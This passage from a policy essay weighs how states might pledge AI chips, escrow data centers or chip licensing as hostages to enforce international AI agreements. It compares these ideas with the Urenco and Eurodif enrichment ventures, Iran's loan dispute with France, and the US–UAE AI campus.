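Remote use also creates a security problem, because A has to send its best model's weights abroad to run it on the pledged chips, and a host that seized the machines might get the weights too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that special hardware might prevent weights from moving to unapproved devices. The host would then gain less from a seizure, which lowers α, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Until then, A might keep its best models at home and use the pledged chips for less-sensitive work, which would make them worth less to it. For overseas sites in general, Brookings'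 *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the main policy question as which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions.

The size of the pledge is a harder problem. Voters and legislators may reject a very large pledge, and a small one will not deter a member from breaking its word. Powerful AI makes this worse if G, the gain from breaking the agreement, grows faster than the pledge. Suppose A pledges chips worth 60 when G is 60. If G then rises to 240 while the chips' value only doubles to 120, A would make a net gain of 120 by breaking its word.

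Patell and Guest tentatively suggest that A could add to the pledge as its economy grows, or pledge things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The first option works only if the gain from domination grows no faster than the pledge. I doubt the second would work, since a government willing to dominate other states might also be willing to lose some artifacts.

Chips may hold their value better than either, because every AI system needs them to run. A state that lost half its chips could run only about half as much AI until it replaced them. But it might accept the loss if the chips it kept at home were enough to dominate B.

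But a pledge too small to stop the most ambitious government could still prevent a war, because it doesn't have to remove every danger. B may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether A will get one and whether A would use it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50 percent that a country which builds superintelligence alone would then gain such an advantage, while Patell and Guest are more doubtful. Suppose B sees a 50 percent chance that A builds superintelligence alone, a 50 percent chance that doing so would give A a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that A would exploit it. The combined risk is 15 percent, so B attacks. If a modest pledge would deter half of the governments that might exploit the advantage, the risk falls to 7.5 percent and B waits.

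Finally, if A were strong enough to dominate B, it might take its chips back from the host by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw A attacking B. A would have to strike B and the host at once, which is harder than striking B alone.

This helps only if the host notices in time and is willing to act against a state that has just shown its strength. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that the host will fail to act, the pledge has to be worth 120 instead of 60. The host gains nothing from wrecked chips, so it has little reason of its own to take the risk.

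### A data center that both sides control

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state can post its own guards at a site abroad, as states typically do at their embassies, but the host government can still seize the site by force. The host can also restrict which people and equipment enter, and monitor the signals that leave.

The compute escrow proposal calls for a neutral data center run by a third state or an international institution, ideally in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both sides inspect the site and share physical control, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree.

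The center is mainly meant to check compliance. One state wants to prove that its AI work follows the rules without revealing its secrets, and the other wants to test this without revealing its tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats mutually trusted data centers as a way to check compliance, and lists them among the mechanisms states need to start developing early. Since an attack on the building could expose both sides' secrets, Harack and colleagues suggest each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that can store data, without the other's consent.

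This right would also strengthen a pledge. In the escrow proposal, the penalty depends on whether the host dares to impose it. In a jointly controlled center, B, which has the most to lose from A's breach, could destroy A's machines itself. A could wipe its weights before anyone copied them, which would leave B less to gain from a false accusation. But B could also panic and destroy the machines when A had done nothing wrong.

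Harack and colleagues list four advantages of moving large amounts of compute to the center. The first three concern simpler, more trustworthy and cheaper checks. The fourth is that a state leaving the agreement could not keep all its compute, which they describe as a "credible commitment mechanism". The chips would in effect be a hostage, although they do not use that word when discussing the center or address how many chips would deter a breach. States could gradually increase the share of their compute in neutral territory, in step with one another, so that neither side had to expose much before the other did.

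The host might itself become a threat. Harack and colleagues argue that hosting a center for checks gives a country little power, and that having several centers in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. The claim that hosting gives little power is weaker for a center that holds a large part of a state's chips. Construction could plausibly start now, but there is no publicly known robust solution to the security problems, and letting rivals inspect the site makes them harder to solve.

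### Penalties without a host

Patell and Guest also describe a penalty that needs no host, which they call automatic degradation. If credible evidence indicates that the US has launched a first strike (an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation), some of its key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, would lock or stop working properly. Their simplest example is a kill switch on the power supply of important military data centers. Negotiators would decide how long the penalty lasts and how it fades.

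The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A similar power to block penalties in an AI project might let a dominant state escape punishment, but without it, a false alarm could be disastrous.

An adversary might also forge evidence of an American strike, causing a false alarm that disables American systems. Patell and Guest contrast this with active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. An adversary has to hide a real attack to defeat a shield but fake one to trigger degradation, and which is easier depends on the sensors. Shields take away the means of attack instead of penalizing an attack, so they are not hostages.

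The US could also escape automatic degradation by building new AI systems without the triggers, though the expense would be some deterrent. More speculatively, the mechanism could treat building such systems as a breach and lock the existing ones.

Among partners, the trigger would be harder to design, since no sensor can detect whether A has given B fair access to a model. Licensing would leave that judgment to people. Harack and colleagues describe chips that work only while they receive valid licenses. If A issues its own licenses, it can leave the agreement and keep its chips running. Having B issue them would let B stop the chips if A left, but would also give B some arbitrary power over A's hardware in the meantime. Harack and colleagues think this arrangement could serve as a credible commitment, especially if each side licensed the other's chips.

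Several states could also share the power to issue licenses. Requiring unanimity would give each of them a veto. If a license needed approval from any two of the three partners, A could not run the chips alone, and B could not block their use unless C agreed.

### Data centers in Mongolia and Canada

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, combines data centers abroad with remote locks on chips. It is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the US could build new data centers in Mongolia and China could build them in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal failed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes American chips that would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. Eventually,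 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either government could halt the chips' work at any time.

Forethought describes a much larger pledge than Patell and Guest do, in which the US would put almost all its data centers in Mongolia. Destroying them would punish a breach and also take away the compute that a cheating state needed to get ahead. The threat therefore puts a large h at risk and lowers G, which eases the problem of size.

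A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that each side can destroy the other's compute only if it is willing to lose its own in return. It also objects that the deal has no real procedures for making decisions. Partners in a shared project would need such procedures to determine whether a breach had occurred.

The remote locks may be the weaker half of the plan. *5 Plan A scenarios* notes that someone with physical access to a chip might disable its controls, and that blowing up a data center is much easier than detecting such tampering on the other side of the world. A partner that relies on locks inside A's territory has to trust that A's engineers cannot remove them. If the chips are in the partner's territory, A has to get past the partner's guards before it can tamper with the locks.

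## Shared uranium enrichment in Europe: Urenco and Eurodif

No state has yet placed its AI chips in escrow, but European governments have shared uranium enrichment equipment since the 1970s through two ventures, Urenco and Eurodif. Urenco's three founding states each ended up with a plant. Eurodif built a single plant in France, and Iran, one of its investors, lent about a billion dollars and never received any uranium.

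Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to the 3 or 4 percent that most power reactors need. Continuing the same process can raise it to about 90 percent, which is suitable for a bomb.

### The Treaty of Almelo

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971. Each had been developing the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones. The treaty, published in English as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), commits them to enrich uranium through joint companies in which each country has the right to an equal stake. Those companies became Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it,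 and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the rest.

A Joint Committee supervises the companies. Each government has one representative and one vote, and every decision has to be unanimous. The committee approves the sites of major installations, the make-up of the companies, and any export of equipment or information outside the three countries. It can also issue directives that the companies must carry out.

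In return, each state gave up the right to enrich uranium commercially with centrifuges on its own. A government that wants to start a new commercial research program must first offer the work to the joint companies. If they don't accept within four months, it can go ahead alone, but it must offer the companies its results before using them. These terms are less strict than those of the three-state AI project, in which B and C closed their programs altogether.

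The treaty also protects members against being cut off. The joint companies must do their best to fill every order from a customer in a member state, even if they have to build new capacity. They are obliged to fill the order if that state covers any extra finance that the companies and the other governments won't provide. The members could still quarrel about prices, but a partner with a rule like this would be harder to hold up than B was.

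Enforcement is weaker. A dispute goes first to the committee, then to the governments, and finally to an arbitration panel whose majority decision is final. But another member can block arbitration by objecting on security grounds. Because the venture is built around a secret technology, a government that wanted to avoid a ruling might easily find such an objection.

No member could give notice to leave during the first ten years, and after that it had to give a year's notice, so the earliest possible exit was July 1982. A state that leaves remains bound by the rules on secrecy, inspections and nuclear weapons until the members agree on replacements. The Dutch government's treaty database lists no withdrawal by any of the three members (Verdragenbank, *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1970).

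### Keeping centrifuges secret

The three governments apply common rules for classifying documents and may use shared information only for the joint work. They also promise not to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them, and the joint companies may not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, check the civilian material, in addition to any checks a member has agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

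These rules did not stop the most damaging leak in the venture's history. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan gained access to centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor, and he took what he had learned to Pakistan's weapons program. He later sold the technology to other countries. Bannink, of the Laka Foundation, a nuclear documentation center, covers Khan's network in a history of Urenco. Khan could take the technology without seizing a plant because he had access to drawings, which many people handled in a venture spread over several countries and their suppliers.

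Unanimity has made deliberate transfers slower and more formal. When the French company Areva wanted to use Urenco's centrifuges and help develop them, the three governments and France concluded a separate agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff. Any of the three governments could have blocked the deal. The text published by the UK government refers to the Treaty of Almelo and records that Areva would not use the process to make weapons-grade uranium.

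### Three countries with plants

Urenco's European plants are at Capenhurst in northwest England, Almelo in the eastern Netherlands, and Gronau in Germany, just across the border from the Dutch city of Enschede. West Germany's first capacity was at Almelo, and Gronau did not start up until 1985. For more than a decade, the venture therefore had no enrichment plant in West Germany, one of its three partners.

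The Treaty of Almelo does not name the sites or give a reason for having more than one. No source shows that the governments intended the siting as an exchange of hostages. The preamble mentions fuel for power stations, European technological cooperation and economic integration.

The spread of Urenco's plants across countries has simpler explanations. Capenhurst had been an enrichment site since the 1950s, so Britain had a ready location. Centrifuges also work in small units, so partners can divide centrifuge halls between countries far more cheaply than they can divide a giant plant. Urenco's expected total starting capacity under the treaty was 350 tonnes of separative work a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Eurodif's plant was designed for 10,800 tonnes, about 31 times as much.

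Other governments had reason to be nervous about enrichment on West German soil because enrichment has military uses. That might explain why Germany started late and why the first German capacity was placed in the Netherlands, but the treaty does not confirm it.

Whatever the motive, the arrangement has some of the effects of a hostage exchange. A government that seized the plant on its territory would put its own stake in its partners' plants at risk, and its two partners could keep enriching uranium without it. Because the Joint Committee must unanimously approve each major site, any government could have vetoed a plan to put all the enrichment plants in one place.

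### France wins the site

Eurodif grew out of proposals that the French president Georges Pompidou made in 1969. The future Urenco partners took part in the early talks but left to pursue the centrifuge. France preferred gaseous diffusion, a method it had already mastered, which pumps uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Sweden also left. In *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, Genton (1980) regrets that Eurodif, which might have been a European public enterprise, became an ordinary company under French private law, with Belgium, Italy and Spain as France's remaining European partners.

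Choosing the site was difficult. According to Genton, the Belgian and Italian locations were at least as good as the French one on economic and technical grounds, and Italy offered larger tax breaks. France secured the plant for Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, with the full backing of its Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was promoting the project and owned the enrichment process, so the other countries could not easily go ahead without it. The Italians remained bitter about the outcome.

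The Eurodif plant cost 15 billion francs, and French firms received 75 percent of the orders, so the partners that did not host it lost a lot of business. Genton also lists two advantages of hosting that matter more for a theory of hostages. France could protect the secret of its diffusion barriers more easily at home, and it avoided the political risk of placing a vital part of its fuel supply in another country.

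Genton was writing more than six years after the site decision, so this may partly be hindsight, but it is the clearest evidence from either venture that a government's representatives thought a foreign state could use a plant on its territory against them. France avoided that risk by hosting the plant at Tricastin, while its partners took it on by investing there.

Each member could take enriched uranium in proportion to its share of the capital. The table shows these shares in 1980, including indirect holdings, and how much enriched uranium each would bring at full capacity.

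| Country | Share of Eurodif | Enrichment entitlement, tonnes of separative work a year | Eurodif plant on its territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 51.53% | 5,565 | Yes |
| Italy | 16.25% | 1,755 | No |
| Spain | 11.11% | 1,200 | No |
| Belgium | 11.11% | 1,200 | No |
| Iran | 10% | 1,080 | No |

Genton estimates that the plant could supply about a hundred 900-megawatt reactors. Iran's one-tenth share would therefore have been enough for about ten.

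### Iran's stake and its loan

Iran joined Eurodif after Sweden left, although Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists it as a founding member. Iran held its 10 percent share indirectly, through a company called Sofidif that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran's atomic energy organization owned 40 percent of Sofidif, and the French side owned the other 60 percent.

Iran's loan was separate from its shareholding in Eurodif. France's Court of Cassation, in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), records that France and Iran agreed on broad scientific and industrial cooperation in 1974. In February 1975 Iran undertook to lend one billion dollars to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Press reports often date the loan to 1974, the year of the wider agreement. Iran's account, which the IAEA circulated, also describes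 a 10 percent share acquired in 1975 and a loan of about a billion dollars.

In 1977 Iran paid a further $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today. By then, Iran had lent money to France, bought into the French plant and paid in advance for some of its output, but France had no equivalent plant in Iran.

France had something at stake in Iran because French firms had won orders to build nuclear power stations there. But Iran could use those orders to put pressure on France only while it still wanted the power stations, and it lost that leverage when it canceled them.

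### The break of 1979

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government decided to abandon the nuclear program. It had already stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended payments it owed as a shareholder and customer. In June 1979 it formally announced that it would stop acquiring enriched uranium.

Iran broke off its Eurodif contract before France had missed any delivery. Genton reports that Eurodif's first delivery of enriched uranium to Iran was not due until January 1981. This order of events is less favorable to Iran than the usual complaint that France took Iran's money and withheld the uranium.

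Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and asked a Paris commercial court to freeze the money that France owed Iran. They obtained the freeze in October 1979, so the Atomic Energy Commission, as debtor, and the French state, as guarantor, were to keep the money while the case went on. Eurodif put its losses from the cancellation at more than 9 billion francs from 1981 to 1990. At the exchange rate of the time, about 4.2 francs to the dollar, that was over $2 billion, or twice the loan.

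The loan now worked like a hostage that Iran had given and France held, though nobody appears to have designed it that way. Its terms did not say that Iran would lose the money if it stopped buying uranium. The loan also did not deter Iran from breaking the contract. The new government no longer wanted what the contract promised, so it gained by escaping years of payments (G), and the risk that a French court would freeze the loan may have seemed too uncertain to matter.

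Williamson's rule is that a hostage should match what the partner has sunk into the deal. The loan may have been too small even by that rule, since it covered only about half of what Eurodif claimed. But Eurodif was a party to a lawsuit and had a strong incentive to claim a large amount, and its figure measured expected losses over a decade rather than money already spent on a plant.

### Ten years in French courts

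The freeze raised the question of whether a court can seize a foreign government's assets, which bears on any pledge of state money. Iran argued that it was immune, and in April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal agreed. The court reasoned that once France repaid the loan, the money would be ordinary public funds of the Iranian state, and it ordered an end to the freeze.

The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned that ruling in 1984. It held that a state can lose its immunity if the frozen assets were meant for a commercial activity and the claim arises from the same activity. A court in Versailles applied this test in 1986 and upheld the freeze. The Court of Cassation rejected Iran's further appeal in March 1989. Although the loan contract did not expressly tie the money to the enrichment plant, judges could look at the related agreements to establish the money's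 purpose.

Iran won in 1982, so these courts were not simply doing what their government wanted. But settling whether the money could remain frozen took almost ten years, and arbitrators still had to decide who owed what. A deposit with written rules for forfeiture would avoid some of that delay. The case differs from the later freezing of Russia's reserves because Eurodif had a direct commercial claim against the owner of the money.

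Meanwhile, the French and Iranian governments initialed an accord in the autumn of 1986, and France then paid Iran $330 million, according to the Iranian news agency report in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). In May 1987, Iran's parliament approved sending the loan dispute to international arbitration, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). France had repaid a total of $630 million by September 1989, and the two sides had just agreed to monthly talks about the rest, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989). The Los Angeles Times (1988) had therefore been premature in describing a French payment in 1988 as the final one.

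### Uranium and the settlement of 1991

In July 1991, Iran's foreign minister came to Paris to sign a deal that seemed close. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* relayed reports from two French newspapers that he had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment and that France had refused. The French foreign ministry would not comment on the reports. Iran had no working nuclear power station, so it had no obvious civilian use for the uranium. France had also just announced that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

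According to Arms Control Today, Iran wanted uranium under the old contract, and France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran still had its indirect share in Eurodif, but this did not help because the plant and any uranium it produced were in France.

France's refusal to deliver enriched uranium to Iran shows that a minority share is worth little when the host decides not to deliver. The refusal hardly counts as hold-up, because France was not demanding more money for fuel that Iran urgently needed, and it had a serious reason to keep the uranium from a country without reactors to burn it.

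In a related case in October 1991, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies 4.06 billion francs, or $716 million, for a canceled power station order, according to MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991). The award showed that Iran could hurt French firms by breaking its contracts, but also that it could be made to compensate them.

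France and Iran settled at the end of 1991. According to Arms Control Today, Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, while French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurer. Iran recovered its $1 billion with a modest nominal return, but US consumer prices were about two and a half times as high in 1991 as in 1975, so the repayment bought less than the original loan would have when Iran made it. France never confiscated the loan, and Iran's penalty was mainly the long wait for repayment.

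Iran also remained a shareholder, but with limited rights. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that, under the 1991 agreements, Iran had no access to Eurodif's technology and no right to take enriched uranium. It could still receive dividends through Sofidif until 2007, when France blocked them to comply with United Nations sanctions. Nearly three decades after the revolution, Iran therefore still had an asset that France could restrict.

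### Captives in Lebanon

During the 1980s, pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon kidnapped several French citizens, and the loan became tied to efforts to free them. In 1986 an Iranian deputy prime minister asked France to repay the loan, hand over Iranian opposition figures and stop supporting Iraq in its war with Iran. The Christian Science Monitor reported these demands and an unconfirmed CBS News story that France had agreed to repay the loan in exchange for the captives.

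French officials denied trading the money for hostages. The diplomat Claude de Kemoularia told reporters that "the problem of the $1 billion has nothing to do with the hostages" (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Asks France for $1 Billion, but Not for Hostages*). But by the time the two governments initialed their accord later in 1986, French officials had repeatedly said they hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free the hostages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan* (1986).

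The last three French captives came home in May 1988. Deseret News' *Release of French captives came with strings attached* cited unnamed sources who said that settling the loan was part of the deal, though it put the loan at $2 billion, twice the amount in the court record. It is reasonably clear that France and Iran negotiated over both the loan and the captives, but none of these reports establishes that anyone kidnapped people because of the loan.

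The French far-left group Action Directe claimed responsibility for the November 1986 murder of Georges Besse, Eurodif's first chairman. Some accounts blame Iran, but any Iranian connection remains speculative.

### Why one venture lasted and the other broke

Urenco's members hosted plants for one another, while Iran hosted nothing for Eurodif. The two ventures differ in too many other ways to conclude that hosting explains why Urenco held together and Iran fell out with Eurodif.

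Iran's revolution best explains the break. The new government had turned against nuclear power and would probably have canceled its orders wherever the plant stood. A half-built enrichment plant in Iran would have given the new leaders something to seize, but it would not have made them want the fuel. Patell and Guest worry about changes of government like this one, which came only four years after the loan.

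The plant's location helps explain what came next. France could keep Iran's money and still enrich uranium for itself and its other customers. Iran had no French asset of similar value to take in return, and its share in the company gave it no practical control over the plant. If each side had held something the other badly needed, both would have had more reason to settle before 1991. But they might also have seized each other's assets and made the dispute worse.

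Italy is a useful test case because it was in much the same physical position as Iran. It had no Eurodif plant, and delays to its nuclear program meant it no longer needed all of its uranium. But Italy negotiated a reduction in its share from 25 percent to 16.25 percent. Genton reports that it refused to sign a 1980 agreement on Eurodif's taxes and safeguards until it got the reduction. France seems to have absorbed most or all of the difference, since its direct holding rose from about 28 percent in 1977 (the figure in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*) to 36.53 percent in 1980.

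Italy's experience suggests that a member without a plant can scale back peacefully if it still has a working relationship with the host. France and Italy were allies and both belonged to the European Community, so France had reasons beyond uranium to accommodate Italy. Italy also kept negotiating, whereas Iran stopped paying and repudiated the whole contract. Alliance ties probably explain part of Urenco's success too, since all three of its founding countries belonged to NATO.

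West Germany fits the hostage explanation poorly. Until Gronau opened, it depended on enrichment capacity in a partner's territory, yet it remained in Urenco. It had a veto on the Joint Committee and, more importantly, its own centrifuge experts. If the Dutch had cut off its supply, it could have built a plant at home, although this would have taken time and might have alarmed its neighbors. Iran did not have this alternative, because France did not share its diffusion technology.

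Arms Control Today points out that Eurodif's European partners also lacked information they would have needed to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new technology. Urenco's members had a more equal position from the start, which may have protected them as much as the location of the plants did. The evidence can't separate the two effects, since Urenco's members eventually had both advantages.

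Urenco's survival also does not show that its plants would have deterred a serious breach. No member has withdrawn, but there is also no record of a government seizing a plant or preparing to do so, and the members may never have had much to gain from seizing one. It is therefore hard to tell whether the plants worked as hostages or whether hostages weren't needed.

Sharing a sensitive technology more equally also increases the risk that it will leak. According to Arms Control Today, Eurodif's design had a security advantage because the foreign investors did not help run the plant, so they had few chances to learn how to build their own. The host country also already had nuclear weapons, so it had no need to divert the plant's uranium to make them. Urenco gave its members more protection from one another but left more places where its designs could leak, as Khan's theft showed. An AI project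 that put working copies of its model weights in several countries would face the same trade-off.

In the mid-2000s, Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a shared plant on Russian soil, which would have kept the technology in one country. Iran pointed to Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers were unreliable and argued that it should make all its own fuel. It may have wanted its own enrichment program anyway, but France's refusal to supply enriched uranium in 1991 gave it a respectable argument for one.

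## The US and Emirati AI campus and the attacks on Gulf data centers

Iran had money tied up in a French plant, while France had nothing comparable in Iran. The AI deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is more balanced. American companies are putting advanced chips in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE has promised to pay for data centers of at least equal size in the United States. If either government broke the deal, the other would have something to seize. Neither government describes the deal that way, however. The damage to American data centers in the Gulf in 2026 came from Iran, which is not a party to the deal.

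### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The US and Emirati presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the site would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, making it the largest AI campus outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the campus's chips.

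Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025). The US planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, so filling the campus would take about five years even if every chip went there.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts the cluster's cost at $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives a similar figure, but for the full 5-gigawatt site. Reuters' version is more plausible because $30 billion would be very little for a site that large.

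The partners planned to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026, according to the developer, Khazna Data Centers, and most other accounts, though the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts that year. A first batch of advanced chips had reached the country by May. By August, Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside them, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still forecast 200 megawatts by the end of the year, though it found the state of the work unclear. The later phases were still only planned.

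### The promise to match it in the United States

A White House fact sheet (2025) gives the main public wording of the Emirati promise, which commits the UAE to invest in, build or finance US data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The UAE could therefore keep its promise by making a loan, as Iran did in France, without owning any buildings. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to those of the US.

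The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to an Emirati program of investment in American digital infrastructure and to joint work on making such investments easier, but it does not mention matching. In July 2026, however, the US announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments, according to *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), published by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

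A Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) instead describes the UAE's promise as matching, dollar for dollar, the value of the chips it receives. If chips made up 60 percent of the cost of a $30 billion data center, for example, matching the chips would take $18 billion, while matching the whole data center would take $30 billion.

The same report gives the clearest evidence of a link between investment and export licenses. A US official said that the first licenses, worth several billion dollars, came after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount. The timing of later licenses would depend partly on how those plans developed. Fortune (2025) also ties chip access to the UAE's wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US over ten years. The pledge is about 2.6 times the UAE's annual output, and the UAE had not broken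 it down into specific projects.

The first licenses covered American companies operating in the UAE, and G42 had to wait. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, provided the company met security and reporting requirements, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. By Heim's figures, that many chips would fill about a third of the first 200 megawatts.

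In July 2026 the US replaced most of these licenses with a list of approved recipients. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. Other companies can apply, and the bureau will consider US national security, foreign policy and the applicant's record of compliance. The rule does not make access conditional on investment. The dollar-for-dollar link therefore seems to have depended on how officials timed licenses in 2025, and it has no obvious role in the new system.

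### What each side could take or idle

The deal exposes three main kinds of asset.

| Asset | Who could take or idle it | Usefulness to that party (α) |
|---|---|---|
| American companies' chips in the UAE | The UAE, by seizing them | High until the chips are out of date |
| Emirati investments in the US | The US, by freezing or seizing them | High if seized |
| G42's data center buildings in the UAE | The US, by withholding chips | Close to 0 |

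American companies already had a lot at stake before the campus opened. By November 2025 Microsoft had more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the UAE and was planning to invest $15.2 billion there, according to Fortune. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the country. The UAE could cut off power to these chips or send police to seize them. It has its own AI engineers, so it could probably use the seized chips, but it could not expect the US to sell it more.

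The US government does not own these chips. If Washington broke the deal and the UAE seized them, Microsoft, Oracle and their shareholders would bear most of the loss. A president deciding whether to cut off the UAE might count only part of that loss, so h may be lower for the US government than the chips' market value suggests. The UAE's leaders are more directly exposed, because state funds and G42 hold many of the assets the US could reach.

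The UAE also has much more at stake. The Commerce Department values the UAE's direct investment in the US at more than $1 trillion. A Fidelity page, *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, describes one example, a $25 billion venture in energy and data centers between an Emirati state fund and an American firm. If the trillion-dollar figure is right, matching a $30 billion data center would add only about 3 percent to what the UAE could already lose. The UAE would be the more exposed partner with or without the matching promise, although the promise makes the deal look balanced.

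G42's buildings resemble the refinery capacity that Shell added in Montreal to serve Imperial. They are on Emirati soil, so the US cannot take them, but they are of little use without American chips. Emirati companies are also building a $980 million, one-gigawatt gas plant to power data centers. If the deal collapsed, the plant would keep more of its value than the buildings because it could supply the grid.

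The US can stop sending chips quickly. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment, and the July rule took effect four days before its official publication. Washington could presumably withdraw its approval just as fast, and it could order American companies to stop running their services in Abu Dhabi. It has less control over chips that G42 owns. G42 is piloting a system that lets US partners see in real time who is using American chips but, as the UAE Embassy describes it, does not let Washington shut them down remotely.

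Recent negotiations suggest that the UAE's position is weak. G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, and then built American monitoring into its data centers. G42's current approval to receive chips expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends it. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must either become US companies by that date or apply again. G42 executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

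This looks something like hold-up, since G42 faces new demands after committing itself to a huge building program. The case is not clear, though, because Washington had worried for years that chips in the UAE might reach China, and G42 can apply for a new approval without changing owners. Microsoft's chips do not seem to protect G42 from this kind of pressure. The UAE could hardly seize them over an expired permit, since that would end its access to American technology and put its investments in the US at risk.

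### The commercial explanation

Neither government presents these assets as hostages. The Commerce Department announced a partnership that would extend American technology and "U.S. AI dominance". The Emirati ambassador wrote of "dual investments" (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

Both sides have good commercial reasons for the deal. The UAE wants to depend less on oil and needs American chips to build an AI industry. American companies get customers, capital and electricity. In the US, projects with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, while Emirati state companies can plan power plants and data centers together. Almost half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, so companies can serve them with less delay from Abu Dhabi than from Virginia. US officials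 also wanted to keep Huawei out of the Gulf, although Huawei had offered Emirati customers only a few thousand older chips.

The matching promise also has a simple explanation, which is that it lets the administration argue that building abroad will not reduce building at home. Some officials still thought the US had settled for too little when it raised the planned allowance from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000, and they wanted more detailed security conditions. They were objecting to the terms of an exchange, which differs from a hostage arrangement. The UAE invests in the US to get chips, and none of the published terms makes it lose those investments if it later misuses the chips.

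Commercial motives are therefore enough to explain the deal. The investments could still serve as hostages in a serious dispute, as Iran's loan did after 1979, but each government would have to guess how far the other would go.

### The strikes of March 2026

The US and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged two data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, all belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Brookings, AWS confirmed structural damage and power cuts, and water from fire suppression systems caused further damage. In September, AWS was still reporting service disruption in the region.

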